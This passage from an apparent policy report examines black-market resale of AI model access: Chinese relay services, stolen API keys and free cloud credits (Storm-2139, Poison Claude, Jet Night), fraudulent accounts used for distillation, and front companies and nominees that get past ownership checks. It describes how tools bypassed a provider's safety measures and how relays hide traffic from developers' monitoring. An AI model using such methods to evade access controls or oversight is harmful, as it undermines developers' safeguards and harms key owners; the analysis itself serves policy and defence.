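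Across the 24 cases, price did not predict how much accuracy fell, although a sample that small could miss a moderate effect. One service charged the full official price for a model sold as GPT-5 that resembled GLM-4-9B. The team did not test Claude and found the services it tested through academic papers, so the study can't show how often Claude relays swap models. It does show that some resellers supply something other than what they advertise, and that customers would have trouble proving it.

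### What the operator can read

A relay must handle the full text of each request to forward it, so its operator can keep everything the customer sends and receives. With a coding assistant, this may include a company's source code, the commands the model ran and the programmer's corrections. Qian reports that some Chinese developers worry about fraud and blackmail, and that others have built their own relays to avoid the risk.

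The logs are also valuable as training data because they show a strong model solving real problems. Several Chinese developers told Qian or wrote publicly that the real profit comes from selling logs, and that cheap access only attracts customers. In May 2026 she considered it unverified whether operators were systematically selling logs. She had found collections of Claude's outputs online with no clear origin, but these could have come from sources other than relay services.

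According to Ahn, Anthropic has since alleged that the Chinese company SenseTime bought records of users' conversations with Claude from a data supplier and used them for distillation. Anthropic made the allegation in a report of 10 September 2026 and said the conversations had passed through relay services. Ahn discloses that he works with MiniMax, which Anthropic also accuses in the report. If Anthropic is right, at least one company has bought relay logs, but that does not show how many relays sell them or what share of their income the sales provide.

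The same risk would apply if an approved user sold vetted access through a relay. Security researchers use vetted access to ask about flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and the relay's operator could read the questions and answers. An outsider would then learn about the flaws without sending any requests to the model.

### The legal case against resellers

Feldman and his co-authors argue that the resellers are breaking the law and that Washington already has the tools to go after them. Their argument appeared in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, in November 2026. Two other writers, Joe Khawam and Ryan Fedasiuk, had proposed measures against distillation and the spread of Chinese open models, which an essay in Lawfare groups into three kinds:

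- adding companies to the Entity List, which restricts what others may export to them
- sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act
- criminal prosecution under the Export Control Reform Act

Adding a relay to the Entity List would probably do little, because Anthropic already refuses to sell to relays and they get their accounts under other names. Sanctions look more useful because they can deter companies outside China from dealing with a relay's operator, who needs foreign servers, phone numbers and payment cards.

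A recent precedent for sanctioning a reseller dates from February 2026, when the US government sanctioned a Russian broker, Sergey Zelenyuk, and his network over the theft and resale of American cyber tools, according to Baker McKenzie. These sanctions were the first use of a law that protects American trade secrets. The comparison is imperfect because Zelenyuk's network dealt in the stolen tools themselves, while a relay sells the use of a model that stays on Anthropic's servers.

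That difference also complicates prosecution under export law, which controls the "release" of technology. A Harvard Law Review essay covers a Commerce Department directive that imposed a licence requirement on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to the essay, using a hosted model probably does not count as a release. Giving someone a compiled program is not a release merely because they might laboriously extract the technology inside, and by the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a release. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that individual answers might qualify if they contain information needed to develop controlled items. Even if he is right, this would not cover most relay traffic, which seems to be ordinary programming.

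A new export rule does not clearly cover relay services. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced it in November to address remote access to advanced chips and servers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China. Relay customers buy answers from a model, and the announcement does not mention resold accounts.

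Even where the law is clear, as it is for stolen cards, it is hard to enforce across borders. Many operators are in China, whose government has shown little interest in stopping them, even though unregistered AI services break its own rules. When American officials protested about distillation, the Chinese embassy called the accusations "pure slander", Lawfare reported. Beijing may still have a reason to act against relays, because they send their customers' data abroad. In September 2026 its internet regulator investigated Chinese AI companies that Anthropic had accused of distillation, and Ahn thinks it did so because two of them had sent Chinese users' data to American models.

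The operators are also hard to identify. Zhang and colleagues found a valid company registration for only one of the 17 services they studied. The name on an account may belong to someone an agent paid for a face scan, so investigators who trace it might find a person who has never heard of the relay. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) proposes using existing law to stop sales of training data built by American firms, which are much easier to find and take to court than relay operators.

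If the authorities shut down a seller, others can take its place. Four of the 17 services in the audit had closed by the time the paper appeared, but the market survived. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can win this kind of contest. Higher prices might not put customers off either, because if enforcement tripled Qian's usual price, a dollar's worth of use would still cost only about 45 cents.

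These objections are strongest against a campaign to close every relay. Legal action could still help if it targeted large pools and their foreign suppliers, because many relays may depend on the same few. Whether this could work depends largely on how concentrated the supply is, which nobody has shown.

### Whether the same trade could sell vetted access

Qian, Lenhard, and Zhang and colleagues all describe the resale of ordinary access, and none reports a relay that sells vetted access. The trade's practice of recruiting people to pass selfie checks could carry over to vetted access, since Anthropic's vetting of individuals can include such a check. But passing it would not be enough without a convincing description of the work.

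The business model would be much harder to copy with vetted accounts. Pools depend on cheap accounts that suppliers can replace within a day. A seller who lost a vetted account might wait weeks for another, with no guarantee of approval. Anthropic also limits the number of users in its higher tiers, so the seller would have to spread the traffic over few accounts, and each would be more conspicuous.

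A sensible seller of vetted accounts would therefore sell to a few trusted customers at high prices and avoid advertising, so their absence from public price lists is only weak evidence that nobody sells them. Demand for vetted accounts would also differ, since most relay customers seem to want programming help, which the general models already provide.

An advertisement for vetted access would not prove a leak, because the seller might supply an ordinary model under a false name. Fingerprinting might not expose the fraud, since Claude Mythos 5.2 and the public Claude Fable 5.2 share an underlying model. An investigator would learn more by checking whether the service answers a question that Fable 5.2 refuses.

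## Stolen keys and free credits sold as cheap AI access

Some relays run on keys stolen from paying customers, and others run on free credit that cloud companies give to new accounts. Security researchers use the term LLMjacking for running AI models on stolen keys or cloud accounts at the victim's expense. Investigators have described three of these services in some detail.

| Service | Where the access came from | Who bore the cost | Main evidence |
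|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | API keys stolen from Microsoft's customers | The customers and Microsoft | Microsoft's court filings |
| Poison Claude | Free credit on new cloud accounts, by the seller's own account | The cloud company | The seller's website, and a user count it exposed by mistake |
| Jet Night | Stolen keys, in Google's judgement | The companies that owned the keys | Google's investigations of attacks on its clients |

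None of the three is known to have sold vetted access, so they bear on it by analogy.

### Why a copied key or token is enough

At login, the server checks the user's password and often a second factor, such as a code from a phone. It then issues a session token and checks only that token on later requests. Someone who copies the token can therefore skip both login checks until the token expires or somebody cancels it.

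Users create API keys so that programs can work on their behalf without an interactive login, according to Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A program that runs overnight, for example, can't type in a code from its owner's phone. This means a thief who copies a key can use it without logging in, even if the owner used a very secure login to create it.

Thieves collect both kinds of credential in bulk with infostealers, malicious programs that copy tokens and keys from a victim's browser (Kirk, 2026, *Inside the underground market for AI access*). Kirk's team at Okta, which makes login systems, studied data released on Telegram in August 2026 from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. The team found thousands of unexpired session tokens and dozens of valid API keys. Many of the tokens were for general accounts at companies such as Google and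 Microsoft, so the number that would open an AI service is probably smaller.

Other thieves persuade people to hand over the token. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that a group Google calls UNC6993 ran a fake portal for joining a community of AI users. The group asked visitors to paste in a token from the real AI service. Visitors never typed in a password, so the usual advice about protecting passwords would not have helped them.

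Unit 42 has handled cases in which attackers found credentials that a company had accidentally exposed and added them to a relay within minutes. Anthropic's seven-day limit on Defense Access keys is long by comparison. To stop the first misuse, the server would have to check where the request came from or tie the credential to a device.

Unit 42 also names Shai-Hulud, the worm AppSec Santa analysed, as a source of stolen keys. Such a worm would steal approved users' tokens along with those of other users.

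### Storm-2139 and Microsoft's lawsuit

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It calls their network Storm-2139. Microsoft says in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* that members gathered customers' credentials from public sources and used them to get into AI services, including Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. They then resold access, with instructions for making prohibited content such as sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

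Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants used stolen API keys, together with software that circumvented the company's safety measures, to generate thousands of harmful images. Creators in the network wrote the tools, providers adapted them and supplied them to customers, often at several price levels, and users made the images.

Storm-2139 is the closest of the three cases to a leak of vetted access, because its customers got a model at someone else's expense and that model refused fewer requests than it should have. Approved users get fewer refusals because a developer has decided to trust them, whereas Microsoft attributes the weaker safeguards in this case to the defendants' software.

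Some of the customers may have just wanted cheap access, not weaker safeguards, even though the service was built for abuse. The complaint describes seven users. Four allegedly made abusive images, and the other three got into Microsoft's systems unlawfully but did not appear to break its content rules. Seven users are too few to say much about the other customers.

The size of the network is uncertain. One email to Microsoft's lawyers described a relay with more than 3,500 users and suggested the group might have stolen millions of dollars' worth of Azure services. Microsoft says several of the emails its lawyers received came from suspected members trying to blame one another, so these numbers are weak evidence.

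The court soon granted a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website important to the operation. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists news of the seizure order on 10 January 2025. After the court unsealed the papers that month, members speculated about who the defendants were and accused each other. Some also published the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers.

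By 27 February 2025, Microsoft had named four defendants, who were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against one of them, who lives in Illinois, for a similar reason. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. It is unclear whether anyone was charged or whether the court reached a final judgment.

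An American court has little direct power over someone in Iran, but the network depended on American infrastructure. Microsoft argued that the Virginia court had jurisdiction partly because companies in the state manage the .org and .net web addresses the defendants used, and because the defendants' software copied images to a server there. A court order can therefore take down a website even if its operator never appears in court.

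Microsoft describes the suit as a powerful deterrent. The members' quarrels show that it disrupted this network, but not that it discouraged anyone else. About a year after Microsoft sued, Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* recorded 35,000 attacks, or 972 a day, on AI systems that their owners had left exposed to the internet. Pillar linked that campaign to a marketplace that resold the access. More people might have tried to sell access without the lawsuit, but these cases don't show whether that is true.

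### Poison Claude and free cloud credit

Poison Claude sells access to Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and takes payment in cryptocurrency. It was one of more than half a dozen services that Okta found advertised on underground forums and messaging apps in 2026. Its operators say on their website that they pool accounts that hold free credit, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new cloud customers, and send each request through one of them. Customers pay 5% to 15% of the official price.

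At those rates, a seller earns between $5 and $15 from $100 of credit. Amazon offered new customers another $100 for completing certain tasks, which would double the seller's earnings. Cloud credit is therefore much more useful to these sellers than the $5 that Anthropic gives new API accounts. Sellers can apparently use free credit to offer discounts of 85% to 95% without stealing anyone's key.

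Okta thinks somebody probably registered the accounts fraudulently, but the claim that free credits fund the service comes from the seller. The seller has a reason to prefer this explanation, since free credit sounds like a harmless loophole and stolen keys might put customers off. The explanation does fit the prices.

The operators also accidentally exposed their user numbers, which showed 881 users, 872 of them active. Kirk later described this as nearly 900 active users taking advantage of the service, which probably reads too much into the count. Few services keep 99% of everyone who ever signed up, so "active" may just mean that the operators haven't closed the account. The number of regular customers could be much lower.

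Poison Claude's operators can read their customers' prompts, as the operators of any relay can. Okta warns that an operator could leak those prompts by accident. That seems quite possible here, since the operators left the location of one of their servers exposed.

Closing the service required several companies to act. Amazon provides the free credit, Anthropic makes the models, and Cloudflare, which relays traffic between websites and their visitors, had a service that hid where the main site was hosted. After Okta reported the service, Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of that site. By 16 July 2026, Cloudflare had declined to act against a second address that the service used.

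Another seller, Ecomagent, claims to use credits meant for startups, which are worth far more. Google offers AI startups up to $350,000, and Anthropic offers between $25,000 and $100,000. Sold at a tenth of the official price, a $350,000 grant would bring in $35,000. Startups have to apply for these credits, so this scheme resembles vetted access more than Poison Claude's does. Either someone has to persuade the company that the applicant is a genuine startup, or a genuine startup has to pass on its credits.

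Okta could not confirm Ecomagent's claim. A sample answer on the seller's website contained an identifier typical of Google's cloud, but Okta saw no such identifier when it tested the service. The seller might have changed suppliers, or the sample might never have represented what customers got.

### Jet Night and the million-dollar bill

Google named Jet Night in November 2026 in *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026). The report draws on attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. According to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026), Google found that some criminals specialise in stealing access while others resell it. Google calls the resellers' relays "LLM Mixers".

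Jet Night advertised unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. Duggan (2026), in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*, compares this with $100 to $250 for a typical legitimate plan, a discount of 40% to 76%. That discount is modest for this market, but the offer of unlimited use is suspicious because an honest reseller would lose money on every heavy user. Jet Night would have needed almost 16,700 monthly payments to cover a bill of $1 million. Google believes Jet Night relies on stolen keys to make a profit.

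Two figures from Google's report have become attached to Jet Night. One is a burst of more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, and the other is a victim's bill of nearly $1 million. Accounts of the report differ on how they fit together:

- Duggan says Jet Night made the requests and passed on the cost.
- David lists the requests under Jet Night but says "one threat actor" made them.
- Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов*, says an attacker sent the requests in a case that Google investigated, and that the victim's costs came through Jet Night.
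- Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, gives the requests and the bill as separate examples. Sugue doesn't name the service behind the bill, but its $60 price matches Jet Night's.

Google therefore seems to tie the bill, and probably the burst of requests, to Jet Night. But the eight hours probably did not produce the whole bill, since each request would then have cost about $2. Unit 42 says relays can generate tens of millions of requests a day and hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees, which suggests a few cents per request.

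Google's own summary, as Muncaster quotes it, also suggests that the burst was more likely part of an attack that lasted days or longer. It lists fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and cumulative charges of up to $1 million before the victim cut off access. If one company had lost nearly $1 million in eight hours, Google would presumably have mentioned that first.

A loss of $100,000 in a day is plausible. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* had already estimated in 2024 that a thief using the most expensive models could cost a victim that much. But as Duggan points out, Google does not give the number of victims or their total losses, and it chose which cases to describe. Unit 42 and Kirk also mention a bill of nearly $1 million, but neither names the victim, so all three could be describing the same attack.

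Sugue reports that in several of Google's cases, the victim had never enabled the AI services that ran up the charges. The thieves got into the victim's cloud account and enabled the services themselves. This would not work with a vetted model, because the developer has to approve the customer first, so a thief would have to find an account that already had approval.

### Discounts, replacement accounts and bans

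The largest discount reported for stolen access is 97%. This figure comes from ClawBeat's *LLMjacking can run up your business’ AI bill fast* (2026), a machine-written summary of a ZDNet article, so it deserves some caution. But it is roughly in line with other evidence. Okta found discounts of 70% to 90% on subscriptions, and the cheapest Chinese relay in Lenhard's ranking had a median discount of 97.8%.

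Sellers also prepare for bans. Okta says they may offer customer support when a developer shuts down an account, and that the more sophisticated ones connect to several providers to limit the disruption. These sellers may therefore lose an account without losing customers, as with the Chinese relays, whose suppliers quickly replace blocked accounts.

The earlier a developer bans an account, the less the seller earns from it. Suppose a seller pays $3 for an account with $100 of free credit and charges customers 10% of the official price. If customers use all the credit, the seller takes in $10 and makes a $7 profit. If the developer bans the account after $30 of use, the seller only breaks even, and any earlier ban causes a loss. The $3 price is invented, but the example shows why a few fast bans can reduce sellers' profits more than many slow ones.

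This reasoning works less well for stolen keys, which may cost the seller almost nothing. Blocking a stolen key also interrupts the work of the company that owns it, and may not remove the thief. In one of Google's cases, the attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts inside the victim's cloud, a method Google calls "burn and rotate". Blocking any one of those accounts would have achieved little while the attacker could make more.

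Bans can create demand for stolen access. Sysdig noted in 2024 that buyers could include people a provider had banned and organisations in sanctioned countries. These customers can't return to the official service if the reseller lets them down.

Still, bans seem to affect what sellers offer. One seller told Okta that a newly created account was better than a hacked one because it was less likely to get shut down. This was a sales pitch, but it suggests that buyers worry about losing accounts.

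Bans should deter more strongly when access is vetted, because a lost account is much harder to replace. Anthropic sees a government ID when it vets an individual, so it could refuse to approve the same person again. That would deter an approved user from selling access but would not deter a thief, who risks only the victim's standing with the developer.

### Attacks through resold access

The best-documented harm from resold access is the abusive images that Storm-2139's customers made. The evidence that hackers also use resold access is more general.

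The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that advises on cyber defence, said on 24 November 2026 that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers had combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

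This supports the claim that resold access contributes to attacks, but it does not show how many attacks depend on it. If resale stopped, some attackers could switch to open models. Familiar attacks of this kind also do not suggest that attackers needed a vetted model.

According to Sugue, Google's investigators also found that thieves used stolen access for their own operations or sold it to other attackers. John Hultquist, chief analyst at the Google Threat Intelligence Group, warned of "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks" if companies fail to secure their AI accounts. Press coverage of Google's report describes the victims' bills in detail but does not identify any attack by a Jet Night customer.

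Many attackers could get AI access without resellers. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* points to public lists of AI providers that offer permanent free use without a credit card, some allowing more than 14,000 requests a day. Much of this free access is to open models. Resold access is more useful to someone who wants the strongest closed models or wants to hide.

Concealment may be the more important benefit for attackers. Kirk argues that using stolen AI accounts makes their activity much harder to trace to its source. The developer's records lead to the company that owns the key. To trace the activity further, investigators need records from the relay, whose operator may be in another country or may not have kept any.

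A vetted account would disguise misuse even better. The developer would have good reason to investigate if a retailer's key were suddenly used to write exploits, but the same requests would look routine coming from a firm that tests its clients' security.

### Offers of vetted accounts

These cases do not show whether anyone is selling vetted accounts. Storm-2139 was active before OpenAI and Anthropic began their vetted cyber programmes. Poison Claude lists only Opus and Sonnet models, which Anthropic sells to the public. According to Duggan, Google says that resellers offer frontier models but does not name any of them.

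A theft that Duggan first wrote about in September 2026 may come closer. Someone stole a key from a non-profit that evaluates AI and used it to run about $600,000 worth of requests over three weeks. AI developers sometimes give evaluators unreleased models or reduced safeguards, but Duggan does not mention either in this case. The theft shows that an organisation with expertise in AI can take weeks to stop someone else using its key.

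Antipov reports that attackers check which models a stolen key can reach before they start using it, so a thief who stole an approved user's key would probably notice if it could reach a restricted model. The thief could then sell that key separately for a higher price.

An advertisement for such a key would not prove that the seller had one. Okta contacted a vendor who was offering accounts at an AI video company for $40. The vendor supplied a username and password, and falsely claimed that the account would become a paid membership after the free trial. A criminal forum had already banned the vendor for cheating customers. Duggan reports that Google also found a seller who had renamed several frontier models, so the model name in an advertisement is not reliable either.

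Even a test purchase could mislead, because a service that answers questions the public model refuses might have a vetted account or might use software to get round the safeguards, as Storm-2139 allegedly did. The developer could check more reliably if an investigator put an unusual phrase in a test question and the developer then searched its retained records for it. If the phrase appeared under an approved user's account, the developer would know whose access had leaked, whereas finding it under an ordinary account would show that the advertisement was false.

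## False accounts and front companies

An organisation that a developer refuses to serve can open accounts under false names, or apply through a company that hides who controls it. Anthropic has accused several Chinese AI laboratories of using tens of thousands of false accounts. Those accounts seem to have had ordinary access, so the case is mainly useful as a comparison for vetted access. Vetted access was directly involved in June 2026, when Anthropic removed SK Telecom from Project Glasswing and the US issued an export order on Anthropic's newest models.

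### Three laboratories and 24,000 accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distillation, or training their own models on Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought | Why Anthropic named it |
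|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Details attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision and the use of software tools | Details attached to the requests matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Request details and infrastructure pointed to it, and the timing fitted its public product plans |

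Anthropic also compared network addresses. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times.

The laboratories reached Claude through relays. The largest network that Anthropic describes ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Many of its accounts may therefore have served ordinary programmers too. Anthropic does not say how many of the network's accounts are among the 24,000 accounts.

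The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which one busy programmer could easily produce. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each. It used several types of account, which made it harder for Anthropic to see that they were connected.

Anthropic says people most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and startups, and that it has tightened the checks on all three. The security research programme is the closest to vetted access, because the applicant has to pass as a researcher. But Anthropic does not say that any of these accounts had reduced safeguards, so the campaigns are not evidence that a laboratory obtained vetted access.

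### How far to trust the attribution

Anthropic runs the servers, so it can reliably count accounts and exchanges. Establishing who was behind them is harder, and Anthropic described its evidence without publishing it. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the post accusing them to argue for export controls on chips.

A match with a senior employee's profile is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it could mean only that the employee used Claude for everyday work. That would break Anthropic's rules but would not be distillation. Some of the traffic probably was everyday work. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, states that MiniMax used Claude Code to write and check its own software, and that Chinese AI companies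 bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

The case against MiniMax is the most convincing, because Anthropic watched the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also like to try new models, but it would be strange for so many accounts working on the same narrow set of tasks to switch together.

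None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The Chinese government responded in July 2026, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3. In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies distil Chinese models. The second point doesn't answer Anthropic's complaint about false accounts, since many developers distil models with permission and don't need false accounts to do so.

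The ministry also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. The argument has some force in Moonshot's case. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 for K3, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. Fable 5 was on sale from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Moonshot therefore had just over five weeks to collect answers and train on them, and Fable 5 was on sale for less than three of those weeks. This might have been enough for the last stage of training, when developers refine a model on a smaller set of good examples, but not for building K3 from the start. Moonshot had not responded when Park reported the allegation in *White House Alleges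 Moonshot AI Conducted 'Covert Industrial Distillation' of Anthropic's Fable*.

The agencies' advisory supports Anthropic's general account and adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies. But some of its details can't be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September.

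### What later reports add

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examined the campaigns in *Adversarial Distillation* (June 2026). The paper relies on the developers' own reports for the size of the campaigns, so it does not independently confirm Anthropic's numbers. It is more useful for understanding how the laboratories stayed hidden.

A developer can judge a request by its content, who sent it, where it came from and how the account behaves over time. CNAS explains that a relay can disguise all of these except the content. The developer still sees each question but may not be able to connect it to others from the same campaign.

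Cloud companies create another gap. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' questions and answers with the model's developer, so Anthropic depends largely on Amazon to notice a false customer. CNAS also found that uncertainty over antitrust and privacy law makes American companies slower to warn each other. A front company that one has caught may therefore be able to apply to another.

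CNAS suggests that the campaigns' similar methods point to sustained and possibly coordinated efforts. A simpler explanation is that the three laboratories bought access from the same market, and perhaps from the same relays.

Its comparison of data volumes also needs correcting. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. CNAS writes that even a third of this would exceed, by orders of magnitude, the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek reportedly used to refine its R1 model. A third would be 8 to 21 times as much. MiniMax's campaign still looks very large by this comparison, but DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. At Lambert's rate, that would be 1.4 billion to 3.6 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 figure.

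Anthropic later accused Alibaba of larger campaigns. In a letter to two US senators on 10 June, it said that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Lawfare puts the number of exchanges at 28.8 million, or about 26 per account per day.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, covers December 2025 to August 2026. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, 93.5 The Lloyd reported. These peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. This count and the spring count cover overlapping periods, so their totals should not be added together. If both are right, the operators needed far fewer accounts at the peak than in the spring,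 perhaps because they were running software agents that make many requests for each task. The number of false accounts is therefore a poor measure of how much a laboratory extracted.

Even a small amount of vetted access would be valuable to a laboratory training its own model. Anthropic's public models refuse most requests to write exploits, so ordinary accounts supply few examples of that work to train on. A front company with vetted access could collect more examples, and Anthropic would have no control over a model trained on them, even if it closed the account.

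### Anthropic's rule on ownership

Checking the name can be enough to expose a false account, but a front company may have a real name, address and papers. Criminals have set up such companies to buy hacking tools from sellers who vet their customers.

Anthropic changed its terms in September 2025 because companies from China and other unsupported regions were using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extends the ban to any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from such a region, wherever it operates. This includes organisations "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by companies headquartered there. Majority ownership is only one example of control, and a firm with a 40% stake and the power to appoint most of the directors might also have it.

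Anthropic's main reason for banning China-controlled firms was that governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if their employees object. It also wanted to stop subsidiaries from using Claude for distillation. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called the ban the first public move by a major American AI company to block customers over foreign ownership, and put the possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions.

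### A worked example from Singapore

Suppose a software company in Singapore applies for vetted access. Its founders own 40%. A holding company in a third country owns the other 60%, and a firm in an excluded country controls the holding company.

If Anthropic checked only the applicant's registration, the applicant would pass, because the check would confirm that it exists and that its name, number and address are correct. The check might also show the holding company as a shareholder, but not who controls that company.

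An ownership check covers the applicant's owners and whoever owns them. If the excluded firm owns all of the holding company, it indirectly owns 60% of the applicant, and Anthropic's rule bars the application.

If the excluded firm owns only 70% of the holding company, the wider wording of the rule should still bar the applicant. A 70% stake is normally enough to decide how the holding company votes, and the holding company's 60% stake is normally enough to decide what the applicant does, so the excluded firm is in control at both steps. A reviewer who only multiplied the stakes would get 42% (0.7 × 0.6), which is below the threshold, and would approve the applicant.

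Checking actual use means looking at who sends the requests, from where and for what work. It might reveal the excluded firm's source code in the questions, or its employees' names in the request details, as Anthropic says it did with Moonshot. It can only begin after the applicant has access. It would also reveal nothing wrong if the Singapore company used the model honestly for its own work, even though the excluded firm could order that company to do otherwise later.

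The excluded firm can get around the ownership check by using a nominee, a person who holds shares in their own name for someone else. The holding company transfers its 60% to a Singapore resident, who privately agrees to vote as the excluded firm directs. The public record then shows a company with only local owners.

| Check | What it reveals with the holding company on record | What it reveals with a nominee on record |
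|---|---|---|
| Company registration | A real company, and perhaps its largest shareholder | A real company that appears to have local owners |
| Ownership | The excluded firm's control | Nothing wrong, unless someone discloses the private agreement |
| Actual use | Whether the excluded firm's staff or projects are using the model | The same, if the developer knows what to look for |

Other signs may suggest that a company's owner is a nominee. The shares may have changed hands shortly before the application, the new owner may have no obvious means of paying for them, or someone else may be paying the company's bills. CNAS recommends extra checks on new resellers that share staff, payment channels or infrastructure with resellers the authorities have already sanctioned. A developer could look for the same links between a new applicant and a company it has banned. None of these signs would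 prove that the owner is a nominee, but they would justify asking more questions before granting access.

### SK Telecom and Project Glasswing

SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, was one of roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added to Glasswing in early June 2026. The White House soon asked Anthropic to remove the company because of alleged ties to China, and Anthropic did so immediately, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. The concern was about SK Telecom's parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. SK Telecom's own business in China was small, with seven employees and about $1.9 million in revenue in 2024.

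SK Telecom denied having any connections to China, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*. SK Group held a stake in the state-owned carrier China Unicom but gave it up in 2009.

Anthropic's 50% rule would not have excluded SK Telecom on these facts. The rule applies to applicants controlled by a company in China, whereas here a Korean group owned businesses in China. Those businesses might give Beijing some leverage over the group, but they do not make SK Telecom a front. The reported objection was to SK Telecom's connections, not to anything it had done with Mythos.

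The government was able to object because it had seen the names of organisations with early access. Anthropic had given it a list of 111, according to a Washington Post report cited in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026). Officials may know about connections that do not appear in any company register, but an applicant has little chance to answer evidence it cannot see.

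### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or any "foreign person", wherever they are (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026).

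The order treated access to the models as an export, even when the user was in the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign person" legally means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any organisation incorporated abroad. An American bank with vetted access could therefore have let a citizen use Mythos 5, but Anthropic would have needed a licence before a colleague on a work visa could use it. The order made no exception for approved users, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

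In practice, everyone lost access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A credential identifies an account or an organisation, but not the user's nationality. Anthropic could have asked customers to declare their employees' nationalities, but checking the answers would have taken time.

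The government eased the order in two steps:

- On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of organisations "and their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of organisations at more than 100.
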